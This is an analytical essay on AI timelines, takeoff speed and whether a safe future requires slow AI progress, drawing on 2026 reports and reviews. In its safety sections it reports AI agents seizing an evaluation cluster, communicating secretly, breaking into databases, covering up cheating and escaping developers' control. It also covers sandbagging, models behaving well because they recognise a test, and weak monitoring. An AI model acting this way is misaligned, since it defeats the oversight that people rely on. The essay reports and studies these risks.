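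The world's AI computing capacity now doubles every seven months, or grows about 3.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI data cited in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026). Bengio and colleagues estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year. At these rates, the share of the world's chips used by those runs grows by half every year, which can't go on indefinitely. New data centres also need power plants and grid connections that can take years to build. Even researchers with many good ideas need chips to test them. Compute growth will therefore probably slow eventually, though 3.3-fold a year would be very fast in any other industry.

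### The gap between test scores and the world

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher whom the AI Futures Project paid to criticise "AI 2040: Plan A", raised a different doubt in July 2026. He accepted that AI's abilities had grown extremely fast. But he thought that people shown today's test scores ten or twenty years ago would have pictured a world in which AI held enormous political power, had made far-reaching scientific breakthroughs, or had at least wiped out much white-collar work. None of that had happened. He said that anyone who now predicts a near-vertical rise in AI's abilities and power should explain why the next decade won't fall short of expectations in the same way.

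Ngo isn't sure what causes the gap. AI systems may rely on memory more than people do, and so do worse on unfamiliar work than their scores suggest. Weak links may also limit what they achieve. He leans towards a third explanation, that clever work doesn't automatically produce lasting progress. He argues that psychology has had very able researchers for decades without making robust progress in understanding the mind. He still expects control over AI to matter about as much in 10 to 20 years as control over the American or Chinese military does today, so the progress he calls "gradual" would be fast by any historical standard.

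Kokotajlo replied that he has been publishing predictions about AI's effects since 2021 and that they have been fairly accurate overall. He overestimated AI-powered persuasion but underestimated AI's contribution to economic growth and the revenue of AI companies. He also asked whether using AI to speed up research inside AI companies counts as an effect on the world. He considers it probably the most important one, and it was happening faster than almost everyone had expected.

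Another participant in the discussion doubted there was a gap to explain. If people had been told that AI could do three-hour programming tasks 80 percent of the time, they might well have guessed something like the current $100 billion of revenue from coding, rather than a transformed world. On this view, people had only misjudged how hard exam questions are for machines. Someone replied that people hadn't imagined systems this broad that were still so far from taking over the world, and that they could be making the same mistake about the next ten years.

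Of Ngo's examples, scientific breakthroughs began to arrive within months, at least in mathematics, but mass unemployment and AI political power have not arrived. Kokotajlo's question about AI companies is harder for Ngo to answer, because an AI company doesn't need a regulator's approval to use its own model and has no old factory to rebuild. If AI can speed up AI research, slow adoption by hospitals and law firms will do little to delay more capable AI.

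### How fast are abilities growing?

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared forecasts of AI progress with 18 months of results in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He found that superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

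| What was forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, who was more bullish than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
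| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of more than 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd chose which forecasts to score, and several were his own, though he judges those harshly. Forecasters have also done better over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for that year was nearly exact on FrontierMath (40 percent, against a result of 40.7) and much too low only on a test of hacking skill. Todd's explanation is that progress had sped up in 2024 and forecasters didn't know whether the faster trend would last, as it did.

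The best-known measure of that trend is METR's time horizon, the length of tasks AI models can complete, measured in human working time. *METR Time Horizons* reports that it has doubled about every three and a half months for recent models, down from seven, which means roughly tenfold growth a year instead of threefold. Its author expected a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The measurements have become very imprecise because models now solve some of the hardest tasks in METR's collection. Timothy B. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that the 12-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.6 had a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours.

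In November 2026, OpenAI released a different kind of evidence, the pretraining losses of three of its models. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki gives the loss on a sample of OpenAI's own code that the models had not seen. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for the model that began producing major mathematical results in 2026. The typical probability given to the correct token therefore rose from 37 percent to 40 and then to 47.

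The same month, METR calculated from these figures in "Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss" that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size and training data, would have suggested a slowdown.

That does not mean AI is improving seven times faster. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Over that period models learned to reason at length and improved enormously at mathematics and programming, mostly through later stages of training that loss doesn't capture. So the baseline for the comparison is a period when loss missed most of the progress. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve may partly be an artefact of measurement, and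 OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the curve. Even so, the figures are evidence against the view, which many people held in 2025, that pretraining was finished.

METR also spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic examining its internal data. It found that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The scores cover tasks that are easy to check. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that they may exaggerate the real improvement and that the earlier rate may have been unusually low. The speed-up is also hard to see from outside, since someone looking only at released models could argue for a single jump with no change in the underlying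 rate, as Mowshowitz observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

The best evidence for slower progress comes from ordinary work. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from inside OpenAI and Google on what their staff get AI to do. From June to October 2026, the length of real task that OpenAI's models could complete 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly than METR's trend or "AI 2027" would imply. Naam attributes this to benchmarks favouring clear-cut tasks that a computer can mark, while real work is messy. Similarly, METR's *Notes* include a study in which maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that passed an automated test. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* also found uneven progress, with a speed-up on three measures of ability but none on a fourth, built from a test that allows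 a model only five attempts and no outside tools.

Naam shows that AI is less capable at real work than its scores suggest, and that the gap may be widening. He shows that progress is slower than some very steep forecasts, but not that it is slow. An unplanned slowdown in AI's abilities looks unlikely over the next year or so. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data for the next 12 months, though it said it wasn't confident and had changed its mind several times during the study. Nobody has good evidence about the 2030s, so a later plateau of the kind some scenario writers describe remains possible.

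### How fast is AI spreading?

Narayanan and Kapoor have been largely right about diffusion so far. There have been no large effects on GDP or employment, though Todd and most other forecasters also expected none by now. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Richard Hanania concedes that people who predicted rapid improvement in AI were clearly correct, and he finds the lack of disruption more puzzling as a result.

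Spending on AI looks much less normal. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026. At $100 billion a year, OpenAI and Anthropic still take in less than a tenth of one percent of world output, so it isn't surprising that economists can't see their effect in the growth figures. Three more years at the 2025 rate would bring their revenue to about $10 trillion, which would be large enough to see. Growth that fast usually slows long before then, but the lack of visible effects today is weak evidence about what the effects will be in 2029.

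Electric motors may also be a poor guide to how fast AI agents will spread. Factories had to be rebuilt around motors, but an agent that can use ordinary software and read email fits into an office with little change. This could shorten the delay in desk work. It will help less where the delay comes from licensing, legal liability or physical equipment, or where customers want a person. AI is therefore likely to spread slowly through most of the economy even if nobody chooses that, though a few industries will probably be exceptions, as software already is.

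### Could takeoff still be slow?

Takeoff depends more on how much AI speeds up AI research than on how the whole economy uses AI. In a simple model used by economists who study research, *A* is the quality of AI methods and *L* is the amount of research effort. The growth rate of *A* is proportional to *L*^λ × *A*^−β, where λ is below 1 if extra researchers get in each other's way, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out. If AI does all the research, effort grows in proportion to *A*, so the growth rate is proportional to *A*^(λ−β).

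The outcome then depends on which exponent is larger. If λ exceeds β by 0.5, each doubling of quality takes about 71 percent as long as the one before, and progress keeps accelerating until it reaches some physical limit. If β is larger by the same amount, each doubling takes 41 percent longer than the one before, and progress keeps slowing even though machines do all the work. The model also leaves out chips. If every idea needs an experiment and the supply of chips is fixed, experiments become the bottleneck, and extra AI researchers add much less.

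METR's study of Anthropic is the most direct evidence that the feedback has started. Anthropic is improving its models at twice the old pace, and METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the speed-up. If so, the pace without AI's help would be about 1.2 times the old one. Luisa Rodriguez explains this estimate for a general audience in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds its own successor.) METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. A burst of hiring or a single breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but neither could explain why it has lasted.

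Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most persuasive. One of the company's founders said that publishing it could help others go faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Some of the remaining evidence is weak. Staff who used the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR gave those answers very little weight, with good reason. In METR's 2025 trial, which Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* summarises, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them 20 percent faster when it had made them 19 percent slower. People probably haven't become better at judging their own speed since then, although models have improved a great deal.

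A twelvefold gain for individuals could be consistent with a twofold gain for the company. If AI made 55 percent of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest alone, the work as a whole would go twice as fast. In that case the weak links are already holding Anthropic back, and much depends on whether AI can take over the remaining 45 percent.

Pachocki gives a different account of OpenAI's acceleration. He attributes the fall in loss mostly to long-running research and investment in compute, and only in smaller part to automation, although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models. He thinks a rapid series of discoveries about pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027. The two companies may really differ, or METR and Pachocki may be dividing the credit differently.

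Two experiments tested AI's research skills more directly, with very different results. In July 2026 METR set six models to work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, and METR estimated that a further 1 percent gain costs about $2,500 in human labour. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that each model could spend up to $10,000 per run. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, achieved gains of about 1 and 1.5 percent, while the apparent gains of two older models turned out to be noise. This is a hard test because people had already found 82 improvements, and it measures only the last stage of optimizing one small program.

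"TasteVal" (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tests whether AI can choose good experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments for eight open-ended AI research tasks and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran them. It used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts, and AI models' efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If experiments are the bottleneck in AI research, this ability would ease it, because a lab could learn more from the same chips. But the test covered only eight tasks, and the AI didn't choose them. An AI that investigates a given question well may be much worse at recognizing which question deserves a year of a company's compute.

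A slow takeoff is still possible, but it is no longer safe to assume. AI probably already speeds up AI research, at least at Anthropic, and nobody outside the companies can yet tell whether λ is larger than β. Some people who know the field well have underestimated the acceleration. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial one, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

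## Does a safe future require slow progress?

Paul Christiano, who led safety work at the US government's main AI agency until 2026, doubts that people could live through fast AI progress safely. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (November 2026), he put the chance of an AI takeover at "something like a coin flip" if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could. By a takeover he means that AI systems with goals of their own would decide what happens on Earth, and a president could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. He did not derive the figure from a model, and he accepts that others might say 10 percent or 90 percent.

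A coin flip is a terrible risk, but it doesn't make slow progress necessary, because half of the fast futures would escape a takeover. To show that a safe future requires slow progress, one has to bring that half down to almost nothing. The case for doing so has three main premises:

1. Making superintelligence safe takes years that extra effort cannot replace.
2. Nobody can correct a serious error with superintelligence afterwards.
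3. Governments and other institutions react more slowly than an intelligence explosion runs.

If all three premises are true, fast progress produces superintelligence before the safety research is finished, nobody intervenes, and the first serious error is irreversible. If the second is false, developers could learn from disasters, as aircraft makers learn from crashes. If the third is false, governments could halt development until the research was done.

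The premises also require different kinds of slowness. If AGI arrives late, researchers have more time beforehand, which helps with the first premise. A late arrival does little about the third, because a parliament would find a one-year intelligence explosion as hard to follow in 2070 as in 2027.

### Does safety research need calendar time?

Michael Vassar's view that thousands of years of philosophical progress will not fit into 20 years is an extreme version of the first premise. Philosophy matters here because somebody has to decide what a superintelligence should want. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) lists some of the choices, such as how far AI should obey governments, follow the general will of humanity, or search for moral truths on its own. Philosophers have argued about such questions since antiquity without settling them.

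But developers may not need the answers before they build anything. With a corrigible AI, one that accepts correction and lets people switch it off, people could leave most of these questions open for as long as they liked. Nobody knows how to make a superintelligence corrigible, but nobody has shown that finding out would take thousands of years. Vassar's argument is a good reason not to fix an AI's values permanently within 20 years, but a much weaker reason to think that nobody can build a safe AGI in that time.

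It helps to separate work that researchers can share out from steps that have to follow one another. If a problem takes *W* researcher-years of shareable work and *S* years of consecutive steps, then *N* researchers need

time = *W*/*N* + *S*.

If the first part takes 10,000 researcher-years, 1,000 people would finish it in ten years, and a million AI researchers of the same ability would finish it in under four days. Fast-thinking AI would also shorten some of *S*, but watching how a system behaves over several years of real use would still take several years, and people would still need time to agree on what they want from it. The first premise is true if the part of *S* that AI can't shorten is long, and there is no good estimate of how long it is.

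Alignment might also be fairly easy. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current language models were "pretty well aligned". He thought he would probably choose what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection over what an average person would, though it would be close. He uses a scale by his colleague Chris Olah, on which alignment might be about as hard as building the steam engine, running the Apollo programme, or solving P versus NP, an open problem in computer science. Engineers made steam engines safer largely by trial and error in use, and Apollo took an enormous effort but reached the Moon in eight years. The number of years available becomes decisive only towards the hard end of the scale.

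Hubinger was still very worried about future models, because the hardest tasks, such as supervising a system smarter than its supervisors, had hardly begun. Since then there has been more to worry about. Christiano argues that current training produces models that want high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, some models learn to cheat more cleverly. In the Hugging Face hack of summer 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computer cluster that ran their evaluation. Christiano thinks the hack unfolded almost as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not see people as obstacles or aim to take over completely.

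Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a sceptical essay, finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, but agrees that they communicated secretly, violated instructions, broke into outside databases and covered up their cheating. That agreement matters more for safety than the dispute about volition, because a developer who cannot stop such behaviour has a problem whether or not the agents chose it.

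Alignment may also improve along with capabilities. More capable models understand requests better, so they misread fewer of them. But a model that cheats on a test may understand what its developers wanted. Astral Codex Ten gives four reasons why AI might become less aligned as it approaches superintelligence: it will act more independently, scheme more coherently, have options unlike anything in its training, and be clever enough to generalise from that training in strange ways.

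#### Can AI do the research?

The most important reply to the first premise is that AI will do the safety research, but if AI speeds up all research equally, it doesn't change which project finishes first. Suppose people would need 20 years to solve alignment and 5 to build superintelligence. If AI makes both ten times as fast, alignment takes two years and superintelligence six months. For alignment to finish first in this example, AI would have to speed it up more than four times as much as it speeds up capabilities research, or developers would have to hold capabilities back while AI worked on alignment.

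Unless people direct it toward safety work, AI may well speed up capabilities research more than safety research. AI learns fastest on tasks that a computer can score, and gains in capability show up in test scores almost immediately, but no test score shows whether a model would act against its owners if it had the chance.

Astral Codex Ten also describes a "bootstraps problem", in which people rely on AI they don't yet trust to design AI they can trust. Mathematicians can quickly trust an AI's proof if a program can check every step, but most safety research has no such checker. A misaligned model could do slightly worse work than it was capable of across thousands of tasks without any one result looking suspicious. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes this danger, called "diffuse sandbagging", though the company thinks it would probably prevent catastrophic harm from the forms of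 misalignment it considers most relevant.

One possible way round the problem is to use models that are slightly misaligned. Developers already get useful work out of such models, and Astral Codex Ten suggests that they could do the same with models as able as top human experts. People would keep those models in guarded data centres, have AI from rival companies and countries monitor them, and use their work to build more trustworthy successors. This could well succeed, but it involves holding AI at that level for years, so it doesn't show that fast progress can be safe.

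The strict form of the first premise therefore remains unproved. Alignment may be a problem on the scale of the Apollo program, or AI may be unusually good at solving it. Relying on either is risky, and AI's skill at mathematics is weak evidence that it will be good at alignment.

### Can people correct a mistake afterwards?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the second premise central to their 2025 book "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies". Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Vassar led under its earlier name. They argue that engineers can test an AI only while it is too weak to defeat them, but what matters is how it behaves once it is strong enough. If it fails then, nobody will be able to repair it. They compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers cannot retrieve when something breaks. Unlike a probe, a superintelligence with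 the wrong goal would also have a reason to resist repair, because it would achieve less of that goal if people changed it.

*The Problem* (Bensinger et al., 2025) sets out MIRI's wider case that AI will not stop at human ability, that superintelligence will very likely pursue goals, that these will very likely be the wrong goals, and that this would be lethal. To support the first claim, it cites the board game Go, where programs went within a year from never having won a match against even the weakest human professionals to never losing one to the best.

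They expect extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's understanding and methods. So they think safety requires better understanding, and slow progress is one way to get it. The second premise also holds at any speed, since there will be a first superintelligence whether it arrives in 2028 or 2128. An error does far more harm if people can't correct it, but that doesn't determine how long they need to avoid making one.

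Gradual progress may give developers practice at handling AI failures. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts that agents started breaking loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, soon reached the internet, and were hacking other companies by July. Several secret groups of cooperating agents formed over the summer, one after another. Ending them didn't require defeating a superintelligence, and the developers could learn from what went wrong. If AI improves in small steps, there may be many such failures before one that people can't undo.

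It is uncertain how much developers can learn from those failures. An AI strong enough to win has options that no weaker system had in any test. A capable model may also recognise a test and behave well for that reason. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its risk assessment, along with the possibility that dangerous abilities change suddenly as models grow. And a warning is useful only if developers have time to act on it before they build the next model. So the practice argument is a good answer to the second premise if takeoff lasts several years, but a poor one if it lasts several months.

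### Why are current models low-risk?

What people can learn from today's models also depends on why those models are safe. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. The evaluation group METR examined this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training.

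They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. From examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they got the impression that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Limited capability is also important in Anthropic's own argument. In its risk report, Anthropic first claims that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do serious harm without getting caught. It also thinks a model is very unlikely to be severely and pervasively misaligned without anyone knowing. If one were, Anthropic thinks it only "somewhat likely" that the company could prevent catastrophic harm.

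The review is good evidence that models' limited capabilities protect people only until models get stronger, so developers need other protections before then. If capabilities grow faster than safeguards, the risk will rise even if the models' motives get no worse.

The review is much weaker evidence that a safe future requires slow progress. It covers only Anthropic's models at one date, and doesn't establish that they are misaligned or that their alignment training has failed. Nor does it show whether adequate safeguards would take six months or thirty years. Jurkovic and colleagues also worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but it removed nothing.

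In *Will AI Harm Us?*, Gus Skorburg (2026) argues that AI agents are far less reliable than they are capable, and that this also guards against a sudden takeover for now. An agent that makes frequent mistakes is unlikely to pull off a plot that has to work on the first attempt. But developers have strong commercial reasons to make agents more reliable, and Skorburg doesn't expect the gap to last.

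### Are institutions too slow?

In November, METR published a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on the danger that AI might automate AI research. The review agrees that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Mowshowitz reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, saying that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The review appeared almost four months after those models, and by then Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier pace.

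The escapes at OpenAI followed a similar timetable. According to Yudkowsky and colleagues, they began in May, OpenAI gave a partial public account at the end of July, and outsiders learned only in August that things had been much worse. Independent inspectors could shorten such delays. But Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that companies still decide how much access groups like METR get, while state legislatures, Congress and the White House slowly work out requirements for audits.

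Astral Codex Ten warns that an intelligence explosion could take the world from fairly normal to fully controlled by a superintelligence in a year or two, which would strain even a nimble and competent government. Cotra has said that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. Mother Jones reports that even among the people most worried about AI, the majority expect the extreme dangers in a few years rather than a few months. Even a few years is little time to pass legislation, let alone negotiate a treaty.

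Institutions sometimes move faster. In March 2020 many governments closed schools, borders and most shops within weeks. But in the Future of Life Institute interview, Vassar said that the American government had lost an enormous amount of public trust and would probably lack support for such strong measures in another emergency. Governments can also make decisions in advance. Stock exchanges, for example, halt trading automatically when prices fall far enough. A similar rule could stop AI training at a given level of ability, if developers measured that level honestly and somebody enforced the rule.

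However, any institution that reacted in time would do so by slowing AI down. These examples suggest that progress need not be slow throughout, but they don't show that people could safely do without the ability to slow it down. Christiano advises slowing down now until companies and governments have the security, governance and risk management to slow down more later, when it matters.

The third premise has the best evidence, and together the three make a strong case that slower progress just before superintelligence would improve the chances of a safe future. They do not show that every fast future ends badly. Showing that would require knowing that alignment is very hard and that AI can't do enough of the alignment work in time, and nobody knows whether either is true.

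### How slow progress could still end badly

Avoiding a sudden takeover would not be enough for a good future. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of society through many small improvements in AI, even if no single advance transforms the world.

People influence large institutions partly because those institutions need them. States need citizens as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. Companies need employees and customers, and culture has until recently depended on people to make it. As AI fills these roles, institutions need people less and have less reason to serve them. A company might replace its analysts with AI because its competitors have. A government that collects most of its revenue from AI companies might then pay more attention to those companies than to voters, and the companies could use AI to shape what voters believe.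 This could happen without any AI being hostile, and each decision would make sense to whoever made it.

Slow progress would give people more time to notice what was happening and pass laws against it. But it might deprive them of a clear warning, such as the accidents that lead governments to negotiate in many scenarios. Kulveit and colleagues think that prevention will take new research, regulation and international coordination, so delay alone would not be enough.

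Skorburg connects this slower danger to AI's unreliability. In his view, unreliability makes a takeover unlikely today, but it also gives people a reason to reorganise their institutions for machines. Waymo's driverless taxis had covered more than 270 million miles by June 2026, with 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads. The company achieved this by starting in parts of suburban Phoenix with new roads, a regular grid and sunny weather. Skorburg expects organisations to make AI reliable at other jobs in a similar way, by rebuilding the work around what machines can do, and he worries about this more than about a rebellion.

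*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual disempowerment scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. This is a fair objection to the claim that disempowerment is inevitable, since people who lose their jobs can still vote and might well interrupt the process. But the scenarios only need to be possible to show that slow progress doesn't guarantee safety.

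**A few people could also take power.** Alignment makes this easier in one way. A would-be dictator has always needed soldiers and officials who obey, and some refuse. AI that does exactly what its owner intends would not refuse, unless its makers had built in limits on what any owner may order. Slower progress gives a country time to create such limits, but slowing AI by letting only a few licensed companies or security agencies run the best models makes the people who control them more powerful.

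Even a short delay can have this effect. Anthropic had powerful Mythos-class models in February 2026 but didn't make them generally available until June. In a reply reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, CEO Dario Amodei describes this as a costly sacrifice that let companies repair their computer systems before others could attack them. That is probably true, but the delay also meant that for four months one company decided who could use some of the best hacking tools in the world.

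**Criminals and governments can misuse AI that is far from superintelligent.** Breakthrough Journal argues that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous or self-aware. Amodei reports worrying results from trials that tested whether Anthropic's models help people with dangerous biology, and says the company has blocked possible attempts to misuse them for biological weapons. These dangers would remain even if AI stopped improving tomorrow. Better defences might reduce them over time, but they would grow as copies of existing models became cheaper and more widely available.

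Finally, a slow transition leaves people exposed to other disasters for longer. Astral Codex Ten mentions nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which advanced AI might help prevent. If the risk of such a catastrophe were 1 percent a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance of at least one over 30 years would be 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26 percent. Estimates of how safe a slow future would be should therefore be well below 100 percent.

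### From "required" to "likely"

Suppose that slow progress really were close to necessary. It would be tempting to conclude that progress will probably be slow, since almost every future in which people survive would be a slow one. Bayes' rule shows what is wrong with this. The share of safe futures in which progress was slow is

P(slow | safe) = P(safe | slow) × P(slow) / P(safe),

where P(safe) = P(safe | slow) × P(slow) + P(safe | fast) × P(fast).

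Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that progress is slow, and the chance of a safe future is 80 percent if progress is slow and 10 percent if it is fast. Then 24 percent of futures are slow and safe (0.3 × 0.8), and 7 percent are fast and safe (0.7 × 0.1). In total, 31 percent of futures are safe, and 77 percent of those (24 / 31) are slow.

Suppose instead that slow progress has only a 5 percent chance and that fast progress is safe only 0.5 percent of the time. The chance of a slow and safe future is then 4 percent, and the chance of a fast and safe one is just under half a percent. The total chance of a safe future drops to about 4.5 percent, but progress is slow in 89 percent of the safe futures. The last row of the table keeps slow progress unlikely but uses Christiano's roughly even odds for fast progress, counting a future without a takeover as safe.

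| Chance of slow progress | Safe if slow | Safe if fast | Chance of a safe future | Share of safe futures that were slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 80% | 10% | 31% | 77% |
| 5% | 80% | 0.5% | 4.5% | 89% |
| 5% | 80% | 50% | 51.5% | 8% |

Slow progress is one-sixth as likely in the second row as in the first, but a larger share of safe futures are slow, because fast progress is so much deadlier. A person can therefore be almost certain that if we survive, progress will have been slow, and still expect neither slow progress nor survival.

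If the second row were right, a historian in 2100 who found people alive and free could reasonably infer that AI had probably developed slowly. Nobody in 2026 can make that inference, because we don't know whether people will still be alive and free then. Our survival so far is very weak evidence about how fast AI will develop. AI has not yet been capable enough to kill everyone, so we would expect to be alive now whether the next ten years bring slow or fast progress.

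Vassar predicted that AGI would arrive late and that people would survive because of it. That inference is reasonable if he has independent reasons to expect slow progress, but not if he expects slow progress because he has already assumed that people survive. What he said in the interview is compatible with either line of reasoning.

His optimism does require a confident forecast. Suppose that safety has an 80 percent chance after slow progress and, to put a number on his "fraction of a percent", 0.5 percent after fast progress. For survival to be more likely than not, the chance of slow progress has to exceed

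(0.5 − 0.005) / (0.8 − 0.005) = 62 percent.

Vassar said little to justify such a figure, apart from his remark about C-3PO. "Slow" here also means slower than a story in which AGI exists by 2040. The evidence from 2026 makes 62 percent hard to defend, even with his unusually demanding definition of AGI. If he lowered the 62 percent to 30, his estimate of survival would have to fall to about 24 percent.

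Independent reasons to expect humanity to survive would justify raising the probability of a slowdown. For example, governments have avoided nuclear war since 1945, which might suggest that people are better at stepping back from disaster than pessimists believe. These reasons would still have to be weighed against the direct evidence that AI is speeding up.

It can still be sensible to plan for slow progress without expecting it. A card player who can win only if the next card is an ace should play the hand as if an ace were coming, but shouldn't bet everything on it. A researcher with a 15-year alignment project is in a similar position, since the project can't help if superintelligence arrives in three years. People can also try to make slow progress more likely. With the figures in the second row, raising its chance from 5 percent to 30 would raise the chance of survival from 4.5 percent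 to 24, provided that slowness itself makes people safer.

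## Can AI be kept narrow and still deliver the benefits?

People would accept a limit on AI more easily if they lost few of its benefits. Some writers have argued for more than a decade that tools alone could provide most of what people want from advanced AI. A tool gives people information or does a bounded job for them, whereas an agent pursues a goal by taking actions it chooses itself.

A narrow AI system covers a limited range of tasks, while a tool has limited freedom to act, so a system can be one without being the other. A route planner is both. A chatbot that can discuss any subject but only answers questions is a tool, though not a narrow one. A self-driving car is a narrow agent, because it acts on its own but only drives.

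### Where the idea came from

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known early case for building AI as a tool. He argued that researchers at the Singularity Institute, who mostly pictured advanced AI as an agent with a goal to maximise, had neglected this safer design. His example, which the forum post *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces, was Google Maps. It plans routes far better than he can, but it only displays them for him to follow or ignore, and it has no goal that it could advance by tricking him.

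In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent differ by one instruction. Both calculate which action would score best on some measure, but a tool then displays that action with an explanation, while an agent carries it out. He believed that even an AGI could run in "tool mode", and that people should expect it to. He therefore wanted AI to have the full range of abilities rather than stay narrow, with people carrying out the actions.

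If a programmer can make an agent safe by replacing "do it" with "show it", anyone who controls the program can undo that protection by changing it back.

According to *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that a powerful tool AI would be hard to build and wasn't obviously the way to develop AGI. The pseudonymous writer Gwern gave the fullest reply in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which argues that agents will beat tools commercially and in intelligence.

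The commercial argument is that a person who approves every decision eventually slows the whole process, which is a crippling disadvantage in a business such as high-speed trading. People also come to contribute less to the decisions. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, the human partner's mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, were increasingly deciding games.

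Gwern also argues that acting helps a system learn. A tool trained on a fixed set of data can learn only from that data, while an agent can choose the next experiment, look up a missing fact, or spend more computation on the hard cases. An agent can also do anything a tool can, by answering and taking no other action, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool.

That last argument is sound, but it leaves open how big the gap is and whether closing it is worth the danger. Laws can also keep an inefficient arrangement going for a long time. Airliners still carry pilots, for example, though Gwern doubts they make flying safer overall. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them will never go away.

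Gwern also doubts that tools are as safe as Karnofsky thought. Users check a tool's answers less as they come to trust it, and a tool's summary of a plan may leave out the one drawback that matters. Even Google Maps changes the traffic it reports, because so many drivers follow its directions.

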